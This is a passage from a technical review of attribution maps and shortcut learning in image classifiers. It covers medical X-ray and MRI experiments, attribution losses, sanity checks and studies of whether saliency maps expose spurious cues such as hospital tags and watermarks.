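| Labels only | 35.6 | 27.9 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 |
| Loss on top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 93.1 |
| Strict limit on rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 |

Applying the loss to top-layer attention more than doubled the plausibility of that map but barely changed the other maps. A layer-by-layer analysis showed that only the top layer had changed. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the network's use of other words was hidden in the lower layers, which the loss did not constrain. Attention alone would have badly misled an auditor, who could have detected the problem by holding DecompX back from training and using it as a check.

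The third row comes from a stricter procedure, which minimised classification errors while keeping the loss on attention rollout close to the lowest value that training could reach. Every map now moved towards the marked words, so an attribution loss can change other maps too if its own map covers the whole network. But the classifier got worse on both familiar reviews and the other source, so a good classifier apparently needs more than the words that people mark.

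Nobody planted a shortcut in these reviews, so the true reliance of each network is unknown, and the evidence for hiding is that the other explainers agree with each other. The maps give little sign that the network used the marked words more, so the improvement on the second set of reviews needs another explanation. Over 15 training runs, the loss mainly reduced the number of runs that did badly on unfamiliar reviews. There was no correlation between a network's plausibility and its performance on the other source, so a developer could not have used the maps to choose the best network.

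### Clean maps without an attribution loss

*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) defends training on attributions, provided that the explainer is already faithful. The method needs no masks. It applies the same transformation to an image and its attribution map, then trains the network to produce the transformed map for the transformed image. The researchers report that, across geometric transformations, the network relied more consistently on the same evidence and the maps agreed more closely.

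However, making maps consistent does not necessarily remove a shortcut. Akter and colleagues point out that a map can highlight a shortcut consistently. If a network relies on a hospital token, its map should follow the token when someone flips the X-ray, and a loss that rewards consistency will not penalize this.

A clean attribution map can also be misleading when the map is not part of the training loss. *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026) describes a method that uses boxes around the object to guide where a network gets its evidence, without optimizing the map. To test the method's limits, the researchers planted a background shortcut in photographs of cats and dogs, taking the animals and backgrounds from separate sets of images so that the backgrounds could not contain traces of the animals. The class activation maps, a family that includes Grad-CAM, were well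 concentrated, yet the network still depended strongly on the background.

This result limits the case for data-level fixes. Boxes and masks carry information about where an attribution map should point, and a network can learn from that information to produce a cleaner map while still using the shortcut, even when no gradient passes through the map. A developer who uses masks to alter training images should therefore test the network on images with random backgrounds, as she would after training with an attribution loss.

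## Evidence from medical images

Researchers who plant a shortcut can also randomise it at test time, but with real medical images they have to find other ways to separate a disease from the cues that accompany it. In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) mixed real X-rays from two sources so that the source predicted the disease in training and the relationship reversed at test time. They expected that making a network use the right anatomy would improve its saliency maps and its accuracy on the test mixture together.

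They trained the same convolutional network, a ResNet-18, in six ways. One was ordinary training, and the other five used masks of the relevant region during training only:

- *Masked* training shuffles the pixels outside the mask, in a new order each time, and keeps the ordinary loss.
- *ActDiff* shows the network both the original image and the shuffled copy, and penalises the distance between the internal features that the two produce.
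- *Adversarial* training adds a second network that tries to tell those two sets of features apart, while the first network learns to fool it.
- *GradMask* penalises the gradient of the difference between the two logits at pixels outside the mask.
- The last is the input-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues.

Only GradMask and the input-gradient penalty are attribution losses. ActDiff and the adversarial method also add terms to the loss, but those terms don't use attribution maps.

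They scored maps from input gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion by how well each map's highest-scoring pixels matched the mask, taking as many pixels as the mask contains. The score is the intersection over union, which is the area shared by the chosen pixels and the mask divided by the total area they cover. A perfect match scores 1. A score of 0.40 means that about 57% of the chosen pixels lie inside the mask, and 0.62 means about 77%.

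### Counting crosses

The first test used synthetic images, each with one or two crosses that the network had to count. In the 500 training images, a small box sat in the bottom right corner whenever there were two crosses and in the bottom left whenever there was one. In the test images, the positions were swapped. The ordinary network scored an AUC of 0, meaning it ranked every pair of one-cross and two-cross test images in the wrong order.

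The network from masked training generalized because the shuffling destroyed the box in every training image, yet its average map still highlighted the box. Viviano and colleagues suggest that filters learned inside the mask can also respond to similar shapes outside it. This response can be harmless. Suppose a network's score is twice the number of crosses, plus 1 for a box in either corner. A faithful map marks the box because removing it would change the score. But every image has a box, so the ranking depends only on the crosses. The shortcut was the box's position, and a highlighted box does not show whether the network uses that position or only responds to the box's edges.

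The other four methods moved the maps off the box. GradMask and the input-gradient penalty trained unstably and never reached the best performance, but they did stop the network from relying on the box. Across all training runs, networks with higher overlap also had higher AUC, as the researchers expected.

### Hospital and view as shortcuts

The relationship disappeared on chest X-rays. One task was to detect an enlarged heart in images from the NIH and from PadChest, a Spanish collection. In the 5,542 training images, 90% of the patients with an enlarged heart came from PadChest, and in the test images 90% came from the NIH. The mask was a circle that left out the edges of the image, because earlier networks had often relied on the patient's shoulder. The other task was to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back or from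 back to front. It had 2,696 training images with the same 90% skew, again reversed in the test images, and the masks were boxes around the signs of pneumonia.

The table gives averages over ten training runs. The three overlap figures are for input gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion, in that order. In the first row, neither the training nor the test images had a skew.

| Training | Site: AUC | Site: overlap | View: AUC | View: overlap |
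|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no skew | 0.93 | 0.48 / 0.42 / 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.17 / 0.10 / 0.11 |
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 / 0.33 / 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.08 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 / 0.38 / 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 / 0.08 / 0.04 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 / 0.58 / 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 / 0.02 / 0.04 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 / 0.32 / 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.07 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 / 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.17 / 0.08 / 0.08 |
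| Input-gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 / 0.33 / 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.11 / 0.05 / 0.08 |

On the site task, masked training had the highest AUC, but its maps were no better than the ordinary network's on two of the three explainers, and its average map marked the shoulder even more strongly. ActDiff and GradMask improved both AUC and map scores. But the gains in AUC were only 0.03 to 0.07, and the results of masked training varied by 0.09 between runs, so the ranking of the three methods is uncertain. All three stayed well below the 0.93 AUC of a network trained without the skew.

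On the view task, ActDiff had the best AUC, and its maps overlapped with the pneumonia boxes less than the ordinary network's did. GradMask had the best overlap, and its AUC was no better than guessing. An AUC near 0.5 is higher than 0.20 because the network has stopped ranking patients by the view, but it has not learned to detect pneumonia.

These experiments barely tested the input-gradient penalty. The hyperparameter search covered weights from 0.0001 to 10 and selected 0.0001 in both tasks, a weight so small that it practically switches the penalty off. The low scores in the last row are therefore weak evidence about how a properly weighted penalty would perform.

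The search also used validation images with the reversed mixture, which a hospital with only its own archive does not have. In an appendix, Viviano and colleagues gave the validation images the same skew as the training images and fixed every penalty weight at 1. On the site task, the ordinary network scored 0.96 in validation but 0.64 on the test. Masked training, which has no weight to choose, had the best test score on both tasks, with 0.78 for site and 0.43 for view. GradMask scored 0.74 and 0.37. No method fixed the view shortcut under these conditions.

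Masked training lowered AUC when the data had no skew and so no shortcut to remove. On the pneumonia task its AUC was 0.50, against 0.76 for ordinary training and 0.75 for GradMask. The pneumonia boxes are small, so shuffling everything outside them leaves training images that look almost nothing like a whole X-ray. The heart task uses a large circle, and there masked training lowered AUC by only 0.03.

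### What a weak relationship means for an auditor

Across the runs on real X-rays, Viviano and colleagues found no correlation between overlap and AUC. On the view task, GradMask's input-gradient maps had an overlap of 0.17, the same as those of the ordinary network trained without the skew. One network performed at chance and the other had an AUC of 0.76, so an auditor who accepted networks by their maps would have accepted both. An auditor who rejected networks with poor maps would have rejected ActDiff, which had the best AUC on that task, and masked training, which had the best on the other task.

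Part of the explanation is that the overlap measures plausibility. A map can score well if the shortcut lies inside the mask, and the circle in the heart task covers most of the chest. The view changes the appearance of the lungs, shoulders and torso together, so no single highlighted patch would reveal that a network relies on it. A map can also score badly because the network responds harmlessly to something outside the mask, like the box in the synthetic images, or because it uses legitimate evidence that the annotator left out.

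The results give less reason to doubt the maps of ordinary networks. In both tasks and with all three explainers, the ordinary network's maps overlapped less with the mask when the training data contained the shortcut. On the site task, the input-gradient overlap was 0.40 with the shortcut and 0.48 without it, and each figure varied by about 0.03 between runs. The comparison is not clean because the two sets of test images had different mixtures, but it suggests that the maps carried some information before anyone tried to repair the network. An auditor could hardly use this difference, since she has no matching network trained on balanced data to compare with.

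Maps of ordinary networks also do badly at the narrower task of warning that a particular prediction is wrong. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network and a transformer on NIH images, then tested both at the NIH, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi, with 303,768 decisions for each network. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms. For each flag, they divided the share of the map inside the chest by the share of the picture that the chest fills, a ratio they call enrichment. A map spread evenly over the picture has an enrichment of 1.

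The convolutional network's median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and wrong flags. The chance that a correct flag had a higher enrichment than a wrong one was 48% at the NIH, 49% at Stanford and 62% in Hanoi. The chance that the network was more confident in the correct flag was higher, at 65%, 61% and 69%.

They then built an error detector from the confidence scores at the NIH. Adding enrichment to it never improved detection by more than about 0.01, and in Hanoi it made the convolutional network's detector worse. At the NIH, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector treated concentration as a sign of error, but in Hanoi such flags were less often wrong. The most likely cause is that the hospitals differ in which findings come up and how often each flag is wrong, because within a single finding the maps barely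 helped predict errors at either place.

The mathematics of Grad-CAM helps to explain why wrong flags look right. The convolutional network averages its last feature maps over the picture and adds them up with class weights $w_{kc}$. The class map $M_c$ applies the same weights before the averaging, so its values over all $H \times W$ positions add up to

$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = HW\,(z_c - b_c)$$

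where $z_c$ is the score of class $c$ and $b_c$ is a constant. Grad-CAM is the positive part of this map. A confident false alarm therefore needs strong evidence somewhere in the picture, and Chapagai and colleagues found that it usually lies in the chest, just as it does for a true finding. Their experiment concerns single predictions, so it leaves open whether many maps together can expose a habit such as reading the hospital token.

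### Brain tumours: five scores for two networks

Akter and colleagues measured what an attribution loss does to plausibility and faithfulness on the same patients. Their data are 3,064 MRI slices from 233 people with one of three brain tumours (meningioma, glioma or a pituitary tumour), and radiologists had outlined each tumour. The task is to name the type. They trained one ResNet-50 in the ordinary way and another with contrastive Grad-CAM consistency (CGC). For image $x_i$ with Grad-CAM map $g(x_i)$ and a random flip or crop $T_i$, the added loss is

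$$L_i = -\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\,g(T_i(x_i)))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\,g(T_j(x_j)))/\tau\big)}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, $\tau$ is a constant, and the sum runs over the images in the batch. Like the consistency method in the previous section, this loss uses no masks and rewards a map that moves with the image. It also rewards a map for differing from the maps of other images.

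The patients were split into five groups, and each group served in turn as the test set. Accuracy was 93.6% for the ordinary network and 94.9% with CGC, a difference smaller than the variation between groups. The table gives the scores of the Grad-CAM maps.

| Score | How it works | Ordinary | CGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing Game | Share of images whose highest-scoring pixel lies inside the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
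| Relevance Mass Accuracy | Share of the map's total score that lies inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion | Start from a neutral image, restore the pixels from the highest-scoring down, and average the class probability along the way (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion | Remove the pixels from the highest-scoring down and average the class probability (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
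| Region removal (IROF) | Divide the image into 70 regions, remove them from the highest-scoring down, and score how fast the probability falls (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The first two scores measure localization, a form of plausibility, and both rose. Relevance Mass Accuracy is the same quantity as the Importance Mass of Dembinsky and colleagues. Even after the gain, 82% of the map's score lay outside the tumour. The other three scores measure faithfulness, and their results are mixed. CGC does better on insertion, the ordinary network does better on deletion, and the two tie on region removal.

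Insertion and deletion both rose by 0.05, which suggests that the network became more confident about half-erased images in general. That would raise its insertion score, where higher is better, and its deletion score, where lower is better. The gap between the two scores is 0.37 for both networks, as one would expect if CGC had made the network a little more tolerant of damage without improving how its maps rank the pixels. These are averages, and the results differ greatly between tumours. For meningioma, insertion got worse, from 0.96 to 0.90, while deletion improved from 0.69 to 0.41.

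Pituitary tumours show how hard these scores are to interpret. Both networks classified them with more than 94% accuracy, yet the ordinary network's highest-scoring pixel fell inside the tumour in only 7% of images. Its region-removal score was 0.91, by far its best for any tumour type, but its insertion score was only 0.43, so the network gave pituitary tumours a low probability whenever much of the image was missing. The removal score might therefore be high because removing almost anything lowered the probability quickly, rather than because the map faithfully shows a network using something other than the tumour.

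Earlier work showed that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from cues outside the tumour, such as the anatomy and the way people chose representative slices. The CGC network's 94.9% accuracy therefore does not establish that it examines the tumours, and nobody can tell whether CGC reduced the network's reliance on these cues without a test set that is free of them.

Akter and colleagues also ran each experiment with a single random seed, so the variation in their results comes from differences between patients, not between training runs. In the X-ray experiments above, the AUC of masked training on the view task varied by 0.16 between runs. They did not measure whether the maps had become more consistent, which is the only thing the loss rewards. Their results still support the conclusion that a gain in localization is not a gain in faithfulness, since one counterexample is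 enough, but whether CGC helps or harms in general remains unknown.

### What planted and clinical shortcuts can each show

Planting a shortcut lets experimenters attribute a loss of accuracy to one known cue. But better maps went with better generalization in the cross-counting task and not in the X-rays, which shows the weakness of this design. A map can show a shortcut like a small box in a corner. A developer who has checked her audit only on planted patches may be trusting it to catch shortcuts, such as the X-ray view, that have no specific location in the image.

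Masking clinical images to remove shortcuts can lower performance or even create a new shortcut. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) reports that masking X-rays tightly to the lungs consistently lowered performance, probably because it removed useful context, while looser masks did less damage. The study split its data by image, so some patients may appear in both the training and test sets. Researchers who classify Alzheimer's disease from MRI scans usually remove the skull first, which improves accuracy. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* argues that this step steers the network towards artificially introduced features related to brain volume.

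A network's accuracy may fall at a new hospital for reasons other than a shortcut, because many things differ between hospitals. When Chapagai and colleagues tested the convolutional network at Stanford, it detected 0.8% of the cases of edema (fluid in the lungs), down from 42.4%. It still ranked the patients well, with an AUC above 0.82, so the problem was much more with the decision threshold than with the ranking. In Hanoi, the average AUC rose from 0.829 to 0.893, probably because five radiologists had agreed on the labels there, while the NIH labels came from software that reads reports. Comparing two networks on the same images from a new hospital gives safer evidence.

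Viviano and colleagues' mixtures fall between the two designs because the images are real and the researchers control the link. However, a complete reversal from 90% to 10% is more extreme than most hospitals would see.

### Repairs tested at other hospitals

The best clinical result for an attribution loss comes from *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias* (Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli, 2024). The loss uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that passes the output score backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer until every pixel has a share. It penalises any share, positive or negative, that falls outside the lungs. They trained on mixed collections, in which sick and healthy patients tend to come from different sources, and tested on X-rays from other places. The table gives the AUC on those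 test X-rays.

| Training | COVID-19 | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.808 | 0.576 |
| Second network cuts out the lungs first | 0.833 | 0.667 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.775 | 0.728 |
| Grad-CAM loss | 0.724 | 0.676 |
| LRP loss | 0.952 | 0.809 |

On tuberculosis images from the same sources as the training data, every network had an AUC above 0.9, so the problem showed up only in the outside test. The LRP loss also beat the lung-cutting method, which is a data-level fix. The lung masks came from software, so both methods worked with imperfect masks. When the researchers skipped the lung-cutting step at test time and gave the classifier whole X-rays, its average F1 score on COVID-19 fell from 0.645 to 0.217, which fits the collapse of masked training on the pneumonia boxes.

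The study did not include shuffling or reweighting, and its researchers devised the method that performed best. Still, the gain is large enough to be hard to dismiss, and it shows that an attribution loss can change how a network behaves at a new hospital. When the researchers also planted shapes in the backgrounds, this network scored the same whether the shapes matched the class, were absent or were misleading.

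The heatmaps in the paper show the network ignoring letters and markings that other networks used. They were made with LRP, and the loss had optimized the network's LRP maps, so the scores on outside data are much better evidence than the heatmaps. Bassi and colleagues also provide Grad-CAM maps, and they compared the LRP maps with lesions marked by a radiologist who had not seen the maps. They report a correlation between the marked lesions and the highlighted areas. This is stronger evidence than an empty background, because the loss only pushes relevance out of the background and does not favor any location within the lungs.

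*Covid-19 detection using chest X-rays*, an earlier study that did not use attribution maps in training, reports that isolating the lungs in each X-ray before classification raised accuracy on external images by 4.7%. A relevance map for the network without this step showed evidence outside the lungs on an X-ray that the network had classified correctly. The map was consistent with the external test, but a few example images are not enough to show how often the two would agree.

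Some later work omits the test on outside data. In *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a network so that its class activation maps resembled lung masks, then used the same maps to measure how much it still depended on the background. The test images came from the same pooled collection as the training images. The researchers also added altered copies of images to the smaller classes before splitting the data, so versions of one X-ray may appear in both the training and test sets. They warn that a concentrated map does not guarantee a correct classification.

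In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used a data-level fix and tested it more widely. The shortcut they studied is the presence of another disease. Networks trained to detect many conditions at once tend to raise all their predictions for a patient who looks ill. They built an image generator that adds a chosen condition to a real X-ray, and radiologists judged 93% of the edited images realistic. When they added a single condition to healthy X-rays, existing networks also became more confident about other conditions. They then trained a network on NIH images and edited copies of them.

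On X-rays from Stanford, the network trained with edited images had an AUC of 0.798 for an enlarged heart, compared with 0.734 for an existing network trained only on real NIH images. For edema, the AUC was 0.762 compared with 0.702. The gains were mostly smaller on the Spanish PadChest images, although the AUC for hernia rose from 0.784 to 0.898, and the AUC for a lung mass fell slightly. Because each edited image contained exactly one added condition, the network also learned a new bias, underestimating the probability of one finding when another was present.

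Cooke and colleagues confirmed the shortcut by comparing saliency maps before and after they edited images to add a second condition. When the uncorrected network predicted the first condition, its map focused on the added one. They did not repeat this analysis on the corrected network. The corrected network responded less to added conditions, but that test used the same generator that produced its training images, so the scores from Stanford and Spain are more independent evidence that the fix worked.

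## Whether maps that were never trained on reveal shortcuts

An attribution map helps an auditor only if it would have looked different had the network learned something else. Viviano and colleagues found that their maps still highlighted the corner box after masked training had made the network's accuracy independent of the box's position, which is a reason to doubt that maps meet this condition. The crudest check is to destroy what a network has learned and see whether its map changes.

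### Maps of networks with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. A map that stays the same throughout cannot help debug the trained network. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it reproduced more than 95% of them. Such a network has memorised its training images and can only guess on new ones, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

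The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. It computes the input gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU unit on the way back, which gives sharp, attractive pictures. These pictures stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sudden changes in brightness without using a network.

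With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the sizes stayed similar, and a viewer could still make out the bird. This is because the method multiplies an average gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so with a black baseline every black pixel scores zero in any network. If a metal token has brightness 0.9 and its surroundings 0.1, the token scores nine times as high for the same average gradient.

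Later papers disagree about whether guided backpropagation passes sanity checks. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the dataset. It used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation and the plain input gradient both passed on these tasks, because their maps marked the object that determined the label and differed from the maps of a random network. A taxonomy of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), still uses guided backpropagation as its example of a method that fails sanity checks. Either way, an auditor can use these tests to discard a method but not to certify one, because a map can change with the weights and still mark the wrong feature.

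### Gradients on parts of an image that carry no information

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. They built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which each image has two blocks stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten digit that determines the class. The other contains a square with two diagonals, which is the same in every image and so gives no information about the class.

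The input gradients of ordinarily trained networks highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, where the map for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images. They proved that it happens in a simplified version of the task for very wide networks with one hidden layer.

Suppose a network computes the linear score $w\cdot t + w\cdot b$, where $t$ is the top block, $b$ is the bottom block, and $w$ is a pattern that responds to the digit and gives zero for the square. The gradient is $w$ on both blocks, whatever the image contains. If blank pixels also give zero, blanking out the square does not change the score. The gradient correctly shows that a digit in that place would matter, but it does not show what produced this prediction. So when a gradient map highlights the corner of an X-ray that has no token, an auditor may have found a network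 that would respond to a token there, or merely one that looks for lung disease everywhere.

To test the assumption on ordinary datasets, they ranked the pixels of every image by gradient size and retrained networks on what was left after deleting the rest:

$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = A_{\text{top }k\%} - A_{\text{bottom }k\%}$$

$A_{\text{top }k\%}$ is the accuracy of a network trained and tested on images that keep only the highest-ranked pixels, and $A_{\text{bottom }k\%}$ is the same for the lowest-ranked. A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means that the pixels with small gradients were more useful. An ordinary network passed this test on photographs of house numbers, but Shah and colleagues conclude from four datasets that the gradients of ordinary networks can grossly violate the assumption. Because the method retrains the network, it measures the information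 in the pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. BlockMNIST avoids this weakness because the experimenters know that the square is uninformative.

### Training that reshapes maps without an attribution loss

Adversarially trained networks did much better in the same experiments. Adversarial training works like the search for harmful perturbations in Heo and colleagues' experiments, except that it may change any pixel and needs no mask. On BlockMNIST, the gradients of these networks highlighted only the digit, and on the four benchmarks they satisfied the assumption reasonably well.

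Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured how much the training procedure changes the maps. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an extra block that blurs the network's early feature maps. None of the three has an attribution term. Their reasoning starts from a one-layer model $f(x) = H(w\cdot x)$, whose gradient is $H'(w\cdot x)\,w$. If the input moves from $x$ to $x'$, the map changes by at most

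$$\sup|H''|\;\|w\|^2\;\|x'-x\|$$

so a function with less curvature and smaller weights has steadier maps.

The table gives their results for the input gradient, in the order ordinary / adversarial / adversarial with blurring. Sparsity is the Gini index, which is higher when the map concentrates on fewer pixels. Instability measures how much a map changes relative to the change in the network's output, and lower is better.

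| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Sparsity | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9 / 79.9 / 80.3 | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 / 80.5 / 80.8 | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 |
| ImageNette | 96.3 / 70.8 / 66.6 | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.54 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and, by this measure, less stable. Blurring restored some stability, but never to the level of ordinary training. Accuracy fell by about 10 points on two datasets and by 25 or more on the third, a loss few hospitals would accept for better attribution maps.

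In a study, 65 participants rated the maps from the blurred networks as more sufficient and trustworthy. These ratings measure plausibility, but no participant had to find a shortcut. A confident-looking map can also do harm, as *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a human study in which people who received uninformative explanations became worse at predicting a classifier's decisions than people who received none.

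These results partly support and partly weaken the case against attribution losses. A developer could get usable maps through adversarial training without optimising any map, and Shah and colleagues' evidence suggests that these maps would be more faithful. But adversarial training changes the maps even though attribution isn't in the loss. An auditor who compares two networks, one of them adversarially trained, cannot tell from the sparser map which network ignores the token.

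### Inflated faithfulness scores

An auditor might hope to settle such doubts with a faithfulness score, but a model can be built to score well. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, did this for text classifiers. One of the scores they attacked, comprehensiveness, deletes the words that an explanation marks as important and records how far the model's confidence drops:

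$$f(\hat y \mid x) - f(\hat y \mid x \setminus \hat e)$$

Texts with missing words are easy to recognise, so a detector was trained to do this and placed in front of the classifier. For a complete text $x$, the classifier answered as before. When the marked words $\hat e$ were removed, the system reported zero confidence in the originally predicted label $\hat y$.

On film reviews, the trick raised the comprehensiveness score of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or explanations for complete reviews. It raised the score of explanations that marked words at random from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME scored without the trick.

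Training on altered images can accidentally have an effect similar to building such a detector into a medical classifier. The Uncertainty term that Dembinsky and colleagues tested rewards a network for giving equal probabilities when a disc covers the item. A network trained this way will lose confidence when the item is deleted, so any map that marks the item should score higher on comprehensiveness, even if the network still uses the shortcut on complete images. Scores can also fall, as faithfulness did after training on foreground-only images.

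### A hospital tag that the auditor does not suspect

Even a faithful map helps only if someone recognises the shortcut in it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested this on hand X-rays (used to estimate bone age), knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The shortcuts were a tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes and a blurred background. Each shortcut marked one class in training. On the hand X-rays, for instance, the tag marked children before puberty.

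They used a behavioural test to establish which networks relied on a signal. They took images that the network did not assign to the marked class, added the signal, and measured the percentage that moved to that class. If more than 85% moved, they called the network spurious. If less than 10% moved for every signal and class, they called it normal.

Then they compared maps using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. The table shows how closely maps of tagged images resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag. The number before the slash is for a network that uses the tag, and the number after it is for one that does not.

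| Task | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.81 / 0.61 |
| Knees | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.76 / 0.63 |
| Dogs | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.79 / 0.77 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

Every method marked the tag almost as clearly in a network that ignored it as in one that used it. For the dogs, the input gradient marked the tag more strongly in the network that ignored it. An auditor who saw a highlighted tag would therefore have learned little about whether the network used it. All the methods did poorly at marking the blurred background, even in networks that relied on it.

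They also compared the two kinds of network on images without the tag, the only kind an auditor has if she doesn't know what to look for. They conclude that these maps gave no sign of the shortcut. But apart from guided backpropagation, the similarities ranged from 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak by their own scale, so the maps did differ. We can't tell whether the tag caused the difference without knowing how similar the maps are for two normal networks that differ only in their random seeds.

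In the last part of the study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw SmoothGrad maps. Some saw TCAV results, which measure how strongly a network responds to a concept the user chooses, such as stripes. Others saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction, and a control group saw only predictions. The researchers warned half of the participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

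| Shown | Normal, no warning | Spurious, no warning | Normal, warned | Spurious, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only participants who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the spurious network, and TCAV requires someone to name the suspect concept. Participants with SmoothGrad rated the spurious network a point below the normal one, with or without a warning, so the maps may have carried some information. But their median rating of 3 was the middle of the scale, and a hospital could easily deploy a model with that rating.

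*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some explainers may be effective after all, and proposed a measure that compares different types of explainers on the same scale when the signal is unknown. The measure still evaluates explainers, in settings where the experimenter knows which networks use the shortcut.

### One watermark and three training sets

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) reports the cleanest recent test. It was prompted by a well-known 2019 finding, in which Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed from LRP maps that a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. Clark and colleagues asked whether LRP would have marked the watermark even if the classifier had not relied on it.

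They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three datasets. In the first, a translucent watermark appears on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it is a shortcut. In the second, it appears on half of each class, so it doesn't help predict the class. The third has no watermarks. They trained networks on each dataset and computed attribution maps for the same test images, with and without the watermark, using five methods including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP.

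Pixels under the watermark received about twice the average importance in all three kinds of network. For LRP and the other methods, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in this importance score. Another 2% to 3% depended on whether the network had learned the watermark as a shortcut (the shortcut network) or had seen it equally often in both classes (the balanced network). If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, 3% means that a watermarked picture gets a higher score from the shortcut network than from the balanced one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An auditor who considers the two networks equally likely and judges one picture by a cut-off halfway between their average scores would be right about 57% of the time.

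When the colour encoding was inverted, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, integrated gradients gave watermarked areas less importance in both the shortcut and the balanced networks. The pictures looked the same, and the networks were about as accurate as before. The drop in importance fits the formula, which multiplies by the pixel's value.

Defenders of attribution maps can reply that a balanced network may use the watermark legitimately. If the watermark covers a dog's ear, a network that detects it can correct for it, and a faithful map should then mark it. But that map would not be enough for an audit, because the auditor needs to tell a correction from a shortcut. Defenders can also reply that the study was narrow. It discarded the signs of the scores and did not test Grad-CAM, occlusion or the plain input gradient. A watermark that appears on 80% of one class and 20% of the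 other is also a weaker shortcut than many in the earlier experiments.

### Detection studies from 2025 and 2026

Several recent studies report detecting shortcuts by attribution, but in most of them the method had information that an auditor with one network and one biased dataset lacks. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) calls such detection "well established" and treats fixing the shortcuts as the open problem.

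*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) studies classifiers that read an image together with a text, and measures how much each contributes to a prediction. It flags a prediction when this split differs from that of a reference population. The method caught every planted image shortcut and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, such as a line naming the hospital site, with no false alarms. A looser threshold caught 81.0% of the text shortcuts, with false-alarm rates of 4.4% and 6.7% on the two datasets. The pools were small, with 10 or 15 inputs per group. The method also needs reference inputs that are free of the shortcut. In a hospital archive where almost every pneumonia case carries the shortcut text, heavy reliance on that text would look normal.

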